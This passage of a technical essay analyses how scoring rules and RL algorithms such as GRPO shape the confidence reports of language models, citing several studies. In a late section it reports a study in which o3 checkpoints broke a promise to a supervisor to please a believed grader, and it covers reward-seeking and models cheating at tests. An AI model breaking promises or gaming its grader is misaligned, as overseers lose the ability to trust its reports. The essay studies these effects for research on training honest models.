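Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, prove a general version for a decision maker who picks among actions at random. If every action has some chance of being chosen whatever the expert reports, a strictly proper score exists. It divides the report-dependent rewards by the probability of the action taken. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same scaling, which makes the expected score independent of the action probabilities. So the developers can check some kinds of answers more often than others, as long as they adjust the multiplier to match.

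Checking only a fraction of answers makes the reward noisier. For an honest model with p = 0.7, the ordinary RLCR reward has a variance of 0.41. Checking a tenth of answers raises the variance to 6.28, so the developers need about 15 times as many responses to measure the average reward equally well. Checking one answer in a hundred would raise the variance to almost 160 times that of the ordinary reward.

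The developers can recover part of this loss with a small change to the formula. They give every rejected answer c², which is an honest model's expected score, and on the answers they check, they add ten times the actual score minus c², that is, 10 × (actual score − c²). The average reward for every possible report stays the same, but the variance falls to 4.12.

Random checking is practical when a person can verify an answer without acting on it. If the only way to test a plan is to carry it out, the developers have to carry out some plans they expect to fail.

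### Choosing between several plans

Developers face the same lack of evidence when a model compares several plans, because they see the result of only the plan they choose. According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score is strictly proper if the reports determine the decision without any randomness. Suppose a model believes that plan A has an 80% chance of success and plan B has a 70% chance. If it reports 80% and 20%, the developers still choose A, so they have no result to check the false figure for B against.

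A weaker guarantee is possible when developers choose the plan with the highest stated chance of success. Othman and Sandholm found a score that gives the model its highest expected reward when the best plan is chosen, and a strict incentive to state that plan's chance honestly. The formula is the same as the RLCR reward, so an honest model's expected score is p², where p is the chosen plan's chance of success.

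This guarantee can fail if the developers use another rule. Suppose B is more expensive, so they choose it only if its stated chance is at least ten points higher than A's. If the true chances are 75% for A and 80% for B, the developers choose A after an honest report, and the model's expected reward is 0.56. The model can raise this to 0.64 by understating A's chance as 65%, because the developers then choose B.

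Chen and Kash solve this problem by letting the score depend on which plan the developers choose. The RLCR reward is 2cy − c², where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For plan A, the developers can add 0.1 to both c and y before applying the formula. An honest model's expected reward is then (p + 0.1)² for A and p² for B, so the model ranks the plans as the developers do.

Another problem can arise when several advisers report in turn and each is rewarded for improving on the previous report. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the current reports are 80% for A and 30% for B, but the next adviser believes the chances are 80% and 75%. Correcting B to 75% brings the adviser no reward, because the developers still choose A. Reporting 81% for B makes them choose B and gives the adviser an average reward of about 0.20 under the RLCR formula.

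### Giving the adviser a share

Many plans have more than two possible results, and a score for predicting the exact result can favour bad plans that are easy to predict. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the best action, which leads to each of m outcomes with equal probability, with a bad action that always leads to the same outcome. Under a quadratic score, an honest adviser expects a score of 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

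If the decision maker always follows the recommendation and the adviser cares only about the score, a proper score can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and about that action's expected utility to the decision maker. It cannot also strictly reward honesty about other features of the forecast, such as the probability of a particular outcome.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that all such scores amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's utility, at prices that don't depend on the recommended action. The adviser buys shares until the next one costs more than it is worth, so the number it buys reveals the utility it expects. It must never hold a negative number of shares, because it would then profit from a bad result.

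For the coding tool, suppose a merged patch is worth 1 to the developers if it works and −2 if it breaks something, while sending the task to an engineer is worth 0.3. The model recommends one option and reports its expected utility, u. The developers then observe the actual utility, y, and give a reward of 2uy − u², which is equivalent to selling the model 2u shares, each worth y, for a total of u². If the model is honest, its expected reward is u².

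If the model is 80% sure that the patch works, merging has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and an expected reward of 0.16. Recommending the engineer earns 0.09, so the model recommends merging. At 75%, merging has an expected utility of 0.25 and an expected reward of about 0.06, so it recommends the engineer. The developers don't need to know whether an unmerged patch would have worked.

A private bonus for acceptance still distorts this choice. With a bonus of 0.04, the model would recommend merging whenever its belief exceeds 74%, but the right cutoff is about 77%. Multiplying the share-based reward by ten without changing the bonus brings the cutoff within about 0.2 percentage points of the right value.

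*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead of shares. Two or more predictors receive scores that add up to zero, so one predictor can't gain just by steering the decision towards a plan that all of them find easy to predict. The principal picks the plan with the most favourable prediction. In every equilibrium, this is the plan the principal would choose with full information. This guarantee is weaker than dominance because it holds only in equilibrium.

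### Predictions that influence the event

A report can also change the probability it describes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this doesn't happen, and that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

Suppose a model forecasts whether a fundraising campaign will reach its target, and an optimistic forecast attracts donors. If the model states a probability c, the chance of success becomes 0.48 + 0.2c. A forecast of 60% is therefore accurate, because it makes the chance of success 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a forecast a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty.

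The expected RLCR reward is 2c(0.48 + 0.2c) − c² = 0.96c − 0.6c², which is highest at c = 0.8. The model therefore reports 80%, although the campaign then has only a 64% chance of success. This report gives an expected reward of 0.384, compared with 0.36 for the honest forecast. If the reward is just minus the squared gap, the forecast is less distorted. The best report is then about 63%, and the true chance is about 61%. The extra point for success was harmless when the forecast couldn't affect the event, but here it gives the model another reason to raise the chance of success.

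Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is typical. If the relationship between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point between the extremes. Moving the forecast slightly away from such a fixed point barely reduces its accuracy, and the resulting change in the event's probability usually raises the score by more than the lost accuracy lowers it. The forecast's error is at most the strength of its influence on the event times the score's stake, divided by the score's weight. In the fundraising example, this limit is 0.2 × 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.16, which equals the gap between 80% and 64%.

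They also simulated 948 random linear relationships with five possible outcomes and a quadratic score. The best forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 0.138 away.

If an event has two outcomes and developers know a limit on the forecast's influence, they can make the error as small as they like by using a score whose weight is large relative to its stake at every confidence level. Both must then grow exponentially. An exponential score that keeps the error within one percentage point when the influence is at most 0.2 needs about 3,000 times as much weight at 90% as at 50%. It would give a model little incentive to be accurate near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily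 small.

Even an honest forecast can be harmful if there are several fixed points. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Under the RLCR reward, an honest forecast of p has an expected reward of p², so an honest model would choose 90% from these three, which is the forecast that makes a run most likely.

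Developers can respond by changing the training objective. They hold the event's probability fixed at the level the last forecast produced, train the model to match it, and repeat. In the fundraising example, a forecast of 80% leads to 64%, then 60.8%, then 60.2%, converging to 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. If there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the model reaches, so the score gives the model no incentive to prefer a bank run.

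*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a theoretical model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate the event. Developers can also withhold a random share of forecasts from everyone who might react to them, and score only the withheld ones. A forecast that nobody reads can't influence the event, so an ordinary proper score works again if the AI model can't tell which forecasts the developers will withhold. The AI model then does best by reporting the campaign's chance of success when donors see no forecast, which may differ from its chance when they see one.

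## Does the training algorithm pass the payments on unchanged?

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest self-assessment has the highest expected reward. But training algorithms convert the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than some benchmark. They then make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If this conversion shrinks the rewards for wrong answers more than those for right ones, the developers are no longer training on the scoring rule they chose.

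### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread.

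Subtracting the mean does no harm as long as each reward depends only on the response it scores, because it lowers every reward in the group by the same amount. The mean includes the response's own reward, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this only shrinks every average advantage by the same factor, (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses.

Dividing by the standard deviation is different, because the standard deviation depends on whether the answer was right. Suppose four responses give the same answer, which has a 60% chance of being right, but state different confidences. Their RLCR rewards have a standard deviation of 0.079 if the answer is right and 0.146 if it is wrong. The last two columns of the table average each advantage over these two outcomes, with weights of 60% and 40%.

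| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average advantage, mean subtracted | Average advantage, also divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.005 | −0.37 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | −0.025 | 0.16 |

When the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the honest report of 60% has the highest average advantage. After the division, reports of 70% and 80% both have a much higher average advantage than the honest one, so training makes them more common.

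### The report that GRPO favours

Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards when the answer is right and s₀ the standard deviation when it is wrong. In a large group, the expected advantage of stating c is approximately

p·(S₁(c) − μ₁)/s₁ + (1 − p)·(S₀(c) − μ₀)/s₀,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average rewards for the two results. These averages don't depend on c, so the best report is the one that maximises

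(p/s₁)·S₁(c) + ((1 − p)/s₀)·S₀(c).

This is the expected score of an agent with a different belief. Dividing both weights by their total shows which one:

target = (p/s₁) / (p/s₁ + (1 − p)/s₀).

Because the score is proper, the best report is now this target. If p = 0.6 and s₀ is twice s₁, the target is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. In the example above, the spreads give a target of about 0.73, so 70% did best among the four reports.

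The model doesn't settle at 75%, because the spreads change as its reports change. Under any smooth proper score, the reward near c changes at a rate of (1 − c)·m(c) for a right answer and −c·m(c) for a wrong one. If the model's reports cluster tightly around c, the spreads are proportional to the sizes of these rates, so s₀/s₁ = c/(1 − c). The target's odds are then the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently states.

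For p = 0.6, the true odds are 1.5 to 1. If the model honestly states about 60%, the target is 69%. Once it states 69%, the target is 77%, and so on towards 100%. The score was proper because the two rates of change differed, and the division has cancelled that difference. The remaining reward acts like one based on the plain gap between confidence and result, for which the best report is always 0% or 100%.

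### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec compared four training algorithms on predicting yes-or-no events, with the logarithmic score as the reward. PPO subtracts a critic's prediction of the reward. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. The other two were GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

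Their synthetic test had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". The model was a small table of adjustable numbers that picked a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern in the cell. The answers came from laboratory data, and the researchers tested the model on genes it had not seen in training.

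| Algorithm | Divides by the spread | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| RLOO | no | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| GRPO | yes | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | no | 0.002 | 0.036 |

In the synthetic test, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it, as the derivation predicts. This problem did not show up in the accuracy scores, which counted any forecast above 50% as a "yes". Accuracy was similar for all four algorithms, at about 75% on the synthetic data and 67% or 68% on the CRISPR data.

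The distortion can cause errors other than overconfidence. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, GRPO's target for each outcome is proportional to its true probability divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs. The target is correct only if all the spreads are equal. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first outcome's spread is twice that of the others. The target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, so training favors a forecast that wrongly ranks the second outcome as the most likely. Forecasts become more extreme if likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, but other patterns of spreads can make them less extreme.

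Even with two outcomes, the target can be too low for a while. If p = 0.6 but the model's reports cluster around 30%, the target is only 39%. The reports then rise, and once they pass 50%, the target passes 60%.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect on GLM-4.5-Air, which searched an archive of dated news articles and forecast 230 real events. They measured the sum of squared gaps over all the outcomes, so lower is better and the worst possible score is 2. The untrained model scored 0.731. Training with the quadratic score as the reward reached 0.673 without division by the spread and 0.763 with it. With the logarithmic score, the results were 0.687 and 0.779. The division therefore made the trained model worse than the untrained one under both rewards. Unusable outputs explain part of the gap between the quadratic runs, since the run with the division produced 121 of them in 3,188 forecasts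 and the other run produced three. The two logarithmic runs had similar numbers of unusable outputs, so they give a cleaner comparison. The accuracy of the model's top choice did not differ significantly within either pair, and the distortion in these runs was overconfidence.

All of this assumes that the responses in a group are right or wrong together. That is always true of forecasts of one event, and of self-assessments when the model keeps giving the same answer. If the answers differ, most groups contain both right and wrong ones. The spread of payments in a very large group is then about the same from group to group, so dividing by it changes the size of the update but not the best report.

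Small groups still cause some distortion. With eight independent answers and p = 0.6, all eight are right about 26 times as often as all eight are wrong. In both cases only the stated confidences differ, so the spread is small and dividing by it magnifies the advantages. Most of that extra weight goes to right answers, which again favours overstating confidence.

### Thresholds written into the prompt

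The division can also remove a penalty's size entirely. This probably explains why the first method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* failed. Each training prompt stated a threshold t, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded t. The reward followed the exam rule that subtracts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. After training with GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Instruct abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. It also abstained too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

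He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to the algorithm. Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, and a fraction f of the responses earn the higher one, H, while the rest earn L. The mean is fH + (1 − f)L and the standard deviation is (H − L)·√(f(1 − f)). The advantages are therefore

- for the higher reward: (1 − f)(H − L) / [(H − L)·√(f(1 − f))] = √((1 − f)/f)
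- for the lower reward: −√(f/(1 − f)).

The difference H − L cancels, so the advantages don't depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. In both cases, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of −1.73 and each abstention 0.58. If it only subtracted the mean, each wrong answer would have an advantage of −0.75 at t = 0.5 and −6.75 at t = 0.9.

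A group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserves some information about the threshold. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Eventually, all the responses in most groups received the same reward, so their advantages were zero.

If a model seldom answers, GRPO teaches it to answer whenever its probability p of being right is above 0.5, whatever penalty the developers chose for wrong answers. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers groups of G responses that contain at most one answer, with abstentions making up the rest. The answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, so the size of the penalty has no effect. With a penalty of 4.5, the developers want answers only when p is above 0.82, but GRPO also encourages answers when p is between 0.5 and 0.82.

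### Restoring the threshold

RLEC, the method of He and colleagues, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the spread. This restores the different penalties for different thresholds, but the penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99, so prompts with high thresholds can dominate training and make it unstable.

The researchers therefore multiply all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)ᵇ. This factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so answering is still the better choice exactly when p is above t. At b = 0 the rewards are unchanged, and at b = 1 they match the bet at price t. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the thresholds have a strong effect early and the updates are smaller later.

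Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with groups of eight responses, and tested on eight sets of questions. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, although 81% is short of the 90% that the highest threshold requires.

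Further runs separated the effects of the changes. When the researchers put the division back, the model again behaved the same way at every threshold. Doubling the group size to 16 under the original method did not help either. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it failed to distinguish them even though the algorithm no longer distorted the reward, which shows that an incentive can favor the right behavior and still be too weak for the model to learn from.

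Asking for a confidence and applying the threshold afterwards worked about as well. He and colleagues measured the average payoff from the bet at price t over ten thresholds. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR earned 0.235 and RLEC 0.214. With a 30-billion-parameter model, RLCR earned 0.236 and RLEC 0.261. They trained each version only once, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

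### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's distribution of responses and the starting model's. With this penalty, the best policy doesn't always give the response with the highest reward. It gives each response a probability proportional to

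(probability under the starting model) × exp(expected reward / β).

If one response's expected reward exceeds another's by d, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by exp(d/β). Che and colleagues derive the same result for the choice between answering and abstaining, assuming the model can adjust its behaviour on each prompt separately.

Stating 90% instead of an honest 70% lowers the expected RLCR reward by 0.04. With a penalty of β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of stating 70% rather than 90% by exp(0.4), or about 1.5. With β = 0.01, it multiplies them by exp(4), or about 55. If the starting model states 90% ten times as often as 70%, the model trained with β = 0.1 still states 90% almost seven times as often, while the model trained with β = 0.01 states 70% more than five times as often as 90%.

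Small misreports are harder to remove than large ones because the loss is the square of the error. If the starting model used every confidence level equally often, its reports after RLCR training would form a bell curve around p with a standard deviation of √(β/2), ignoring the limits at 0% and 100%. That is about 22 percentage points at β = 0.1, 7 at 0.01 and 2 at 0.001.

Without this penalty, multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but with it, the multiplication has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The strength of the pull towards the starting model therefore depends on β relative to the scale of the reward. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. Bereket and Leskovec used 0.001 in the CRISPR test, while neither Ye and colleagues nor He and colleagues used such a penalty in their main runs.

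### When the responses don't differ

An algorithm that compares responses gets no information about confidence levels the model never reports. Suppose a policy model states 90% confidence in every response, but only 60% of its answers are right. Its average reward is poor, and training can reward the right answers and penalise the wrong ones. But because no response states 60%, the algorithm can't detect that 60% would have earned more.

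Training gets only a weak signal from reports the model rarely makes. If the model states a lower figure once in a thousand responses, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will include a lower figure. Different reports can also earn the same reward, for example when the developers use only one threshold.

Abstention can produce a more damaging version of this problem. Let a be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. Che and colleagues show that the reward changes the log-odds of answering at a rate proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a = 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a = 0.001. The effect of the starting-model penalty contains the same factor, so once a model has nearly stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty does much to make it start again.

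A model can learn to stop answering altogether even if it knows many of the answers. If the training questions are mostly too hard, answering loses points on average, so training lowers the probability of answering. The same parameters govern easy and hard questions, so the model also stops answering the easy ones. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress.

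Che and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They measured the probability of answering on 500 questions that the model usually got right. In all three runs, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. As a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. These runs used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread, so that division didn't cause the fall. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as quickly, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps, though not on every question.

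Some training systems discard any group of responses that all receive the same reward and sample a new group. This makes each update more informative but requires more responses per update. Che and colleagues prove that the average push per sampled response stays the same, so the method doesn't prevent the collapse.

To remedy this, they make the model answer every question during training, reward it much as RLCR does, and apply the threshold only when people use the model. On the same mixture of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model then answered about 80% of the questions it was capable of answering, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so the experiment did not test confidence stated in words.

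They also recommend giving correctness more weight than RLCR does. An honest model's expected RLCR reward is p², so raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. If a right answer earned two points instead of one, the same improvement would add 0.11. With the original weight, a model that gets almost everything wrong and reports low confidence gains little reward by improving slightly.

RLEC also lets the model abstain during training, but the model did not learn to abstain every time. This may be because many training prompts set low thresholds, at which answering usually earns more reward than abstaining.

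### Rewards that depend on the other responses

Subtracting the group mean is harmless only if a response has no effect on the other rewards in its group. Bonuses for novelty, rewards for agreeing with the majority and peer prediction between samples of one model all break this condition. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that, in a group of G responses, the average update gives a response's own reward a weight of 1 and its total effect on the others' rewards a weight of −1/(G − 1). A response can therefore gain by lowering the others' rewards.

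Dominant-strategy truthfulness concerns each participant's own payment, so the weight on the other participants' payments should be zero. Kong's peer-prediction payment shows why a nonzero weight matters, since both participants in a pair receive the same amount. If two samples from one model make up the whole group, their rewards are always equal, so both advantages are zero and the payment gives no incentive. If each sample's reward is its average payment over the rest of the group, two-thirds of the incentive remains in a group of four and six-sevenths in a group of eight. If this payment were the whole reward, the loss would only slow training down. If the developers added it to another reward, it would count for less than they intended.

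Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The group's average reward was highest when the answers matched the distribution in that country. On new questions, the untrained model's squared distance from the real distribution was 0.197. With two responses per group, GRPO without the division raised the distance to 0.491, because the model almost always gave the majority answer. Larger groups helped only partly. With eight responses per group, the distance was 0.179.

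The researchers' own method credits each response with the difference it makes to the group's average reward, so the response's effect on the others' rewards gets a weight of +1. With two responses per group, this method reduced the distance to 0.081. It suits developers who want the best result for the group. In peer prediction, each participant should maximise its own payment, so developers can instead subtract a benchmark computed from other prompts, which gives the others' rewards a weight of zero.

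### Settings that keep honesty the best report

The RLCR reward depends only on the response that earns it, so the honest report remains the best one under PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division. Omitting the division seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. With a plain correctness reward, He and colleagues measured 58.2% without it and 58.5% with it. They note that other researchers credit the division with faster and more stable training. Developers who want to control the size of the updates can divide all advantages by one fixed number, which does not favour either result.

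Clipping, another common feature, limits how far one batch of responses can change the model. In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic test, calibration barely changed whether the model was updated once or ten times per batch, and whether clipping was loose or very tight.

Limits on the score itself are riskier. Ye and colleagues point out that programmers often avoid infinite penalties under the logarithmic score by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A model that is 99.95% sure then gets its best expected score by stating 100%, since the penalty for being wrong is the same as if it had stated 99.95%.

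If developers use a starting-model penalty, they should decide which misreports matter and choose β accordingly. Under RLCR, misreporting confidence by ten percentage points lowers the expected reward by 0.01. This changes the odds of the accurate report relative to the misreport by a factor of only 2.7 at β = 0.01, but about 22,000 at β = 0.001. Developers should also require a stated confidence with every answer and, before training begins, check that the reports vary within groups.

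A developer can test the complete set-up by extending the regret audit from rewards to advantages. They sample groups of responses from the current policy model, compute the advantages with the actual training code, and average them for each stated confidence, separately for right and wrong answers. For each belief p that an answer is right, they weight the right-answer average by p and the wrong-answer average by 1 − p. Training favours the stated confidence with the highest sum. The spreads depend on the reports the policy model currently makes, so the groups must come from that model, and the developer should repeat the test as its reports change.

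## Does a language model value payments as the theorem assumes?

Quasilinear utility, the value of an outcome minus a payment, assumes that values and payments share one unit, that every unit of payment counts the same, that the agent can pay any amount, and that its values don't change while the mechanism runs. A large company bidding on a small contract roughly meets these assumptions. A policy model has only a reward, so whether it meets them depends on what reward is to the model.

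During training, reward changes the model's parameters even if the model neither wants nor represents it. A trained model might also come to want reward, or money, as a bidder does. Developers can check the four assumptions in their training code, but they need experiments to find out what a model wants.

### Reward as a force on the parameters

RLCR combines the point for a correct answer and the penalty for misjudged confidence into one number, so the two share a unit. A training algorithm that only subtracts a baseline from the reward weights each response in proportion to its advantage, so every unit of reward counts the same. The model can't run out of reward, and the reward formula stays fixed unless the developers change it or retrain the reward model.

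Ordinary engineering choices can break these properties. Suppose developers replace every reward below −0.25 with −0.25, so that a few bad scores don't destabilise training. The cap works like a budget limit, because a wrong answer never loses the model more than 0.25, however overconfident it was. A model that states 100% then earns 1 if it is right and −0.25 if it is wrong, which averages 1.25p − 0.25. An honest report earns p² on average when p is at most 0.5, which is less than 1.25p − 0.25 for any p above 0.25. When p is above 0.5, the cap already applies to the honest report, so raising c increases the reward for a right answer without increasing the penalty for a wrong one. The best report is therefore 100% for every belief between 25% and 100%.

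A filter can do similar damage. Suppose developers score many responses and train the model to imitate only those with an RLCR reward of at least 0.95. Those responses are all right answers with a stated confidence of at least 78%. The model learns to state high confidence whatever it believes, even though the score is proper.

### Does a trained model want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward usually won't become the main goal of an agent trained with policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. It strengthens a computation aimed at getting reward only if that computation was already contributing to the action. Turner therefore regards reward as a reinforcement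 schedule rather than a utility function, which would express how good an outcome is for the agent.

Turner points out that the theorems guaranteeing that learning ends in a reward-maximising policy require far more exploration than real agents can manage. For example, a robot that has never pressed its own reward button has never been reinforced for pressing it. Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness but people mostly pursue other things.

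Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a model that understands its situation and picks the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that only tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it. He thought incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, replied that a model may come to care about the task early in training, while reward and task completion still coincide. Other pressures, such as regularisation (which typically favours simpler models), could then outweigh a small difference in reward.

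This dispute matters most when the grader makes mistakes. With an accurate answer key and a proper scoring rule, the honest report also gets the most reward. When a grader favours confident wrong answers, honest reports repeatedly get less reward than dishonest ones, and Christiano expects reward-seeking to win under these conditions. Language models have also been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, and Turner's essay does not analyse the effect of that pretraining.

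Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They used checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from an OpenAI o3 run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

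| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward task completion | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotes. Later checkpoints shifted further towards the grader's supposed preference, while comparisons between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed little. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training on cheating at tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

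This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make some models pursue reward, but it doesn't show that they value it quasilinearly. The documents varied which behaviour the grader supposedly rewards, not the size of the reward, so we can't tell from the results whether a model values a reward of 2 twice as much as a reward of 1, or how much reward would compensate it for doing a task badly. Researchers could test this by varying the amounts in the documents and finding the amount at which the model switches behaviour.

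Whether a model seeks reward also affects how it behaves after training. A model that has only learned a habit of calibrated reporting may keep the habit when nobody scores its answers, but a reward-seeking model has a reason to be honest only while it believes that its answers are scored with a proper scoring rule.

### What curvature does to the report

Suppose a model wants reward, but each extra unit matters less the more it has. One example is a utility equal to the square root of 1 plus the RLCR reward. The expected utility of stating c is

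p·√(1 + 2c − c²) + (1 − p)·√(1 − c²).

For p = 0.7, this is highest at c ≈ 0.58. The model understates because the rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by 2c, so a lower report reduces its risk. A model whose utility is the square of 1 plus the reward is risk-seeking and overstates. The table compares the best reports, and its last column covers the capped reward from the earlier example.

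| True belief | Every unit counts the same | Square-root utility | Squared utility | Losses capped at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

If the developers knew the model had square-root utility, they could convert a report of 58% back into a belief of 70%. Without that knowledge, they can't tell whether the report reflects risk aversion or a mistaken belief, even if an answer key shows that 70% of the answers stated at 58% are right.

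### Paying in chances of one prize

The developers can avoid this problem by offering a single prize and letting the report determine the chance of winning it. Healy's list of 100 choices works this way, since the prize is $8 in every row. Karni published a mechanism of this kind for probabilities in 2009, and Hossain and Okui extended the idea to other proper scores in 2013.

To derive the winning chance, suppose the developers draw a number t uniformly between 0 and 1. If t is below the stated confidence c, the model wins the prize when its answer is right, which has probability p. If t is above c, the model wins with probability t. The total chance is

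∫₀ᶜ p dt + ∫ from c to 1 of t dt = c·p + (1 − c²)/2.

If a model's belief is p and it reports c, its chance of winning changes with c at a rate of p − c, so the chance is highest at c = p. A model whose belief is 70% wins 74.5% of the time if it reports 70%, 73.8% if it reports 58%, and 72.5% if it reports 90%.

The curvature of the model's utility function no longer matters because the model either gets the prize or doesn't. If it wins with probability w, its expected utility is w times the utility of having the prize plus 1 − w times the utility of not having it, which rises with w for any model that prefers having the prize. The argument requires that the prize be worth the same to the model whether its answer is right or wrong, and that the report not affect anything else the model cares about.

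Prize draws would also fix the filter in the earlier example. If developers kept the responses that won a prize instead of those with the highest scores, the honest report would have the best chance of being kept. Prize draws do not remove the distortion from GRPO's division by the spread, which acts on the rewards themselves.

A prize draw adds noise. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how much the draw reduces a score's sensitivity to better information, relative to the score's random variation. For an honest model with p = 0.7 under the RLCR reward, this ratio falls by a factor of about 1.36, so the developers would need almost twice as many responses to measure the same incentive equally well.

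If a model answers many independent questions and each has its own prize draw, honesty is still best for any utility that rises with the number of prizes. But if the answers are all right or wrong together, a model that dislikes risk can make its total more predictable by understating its confidence. Counting only one randomly chosen draw removes this incentive.

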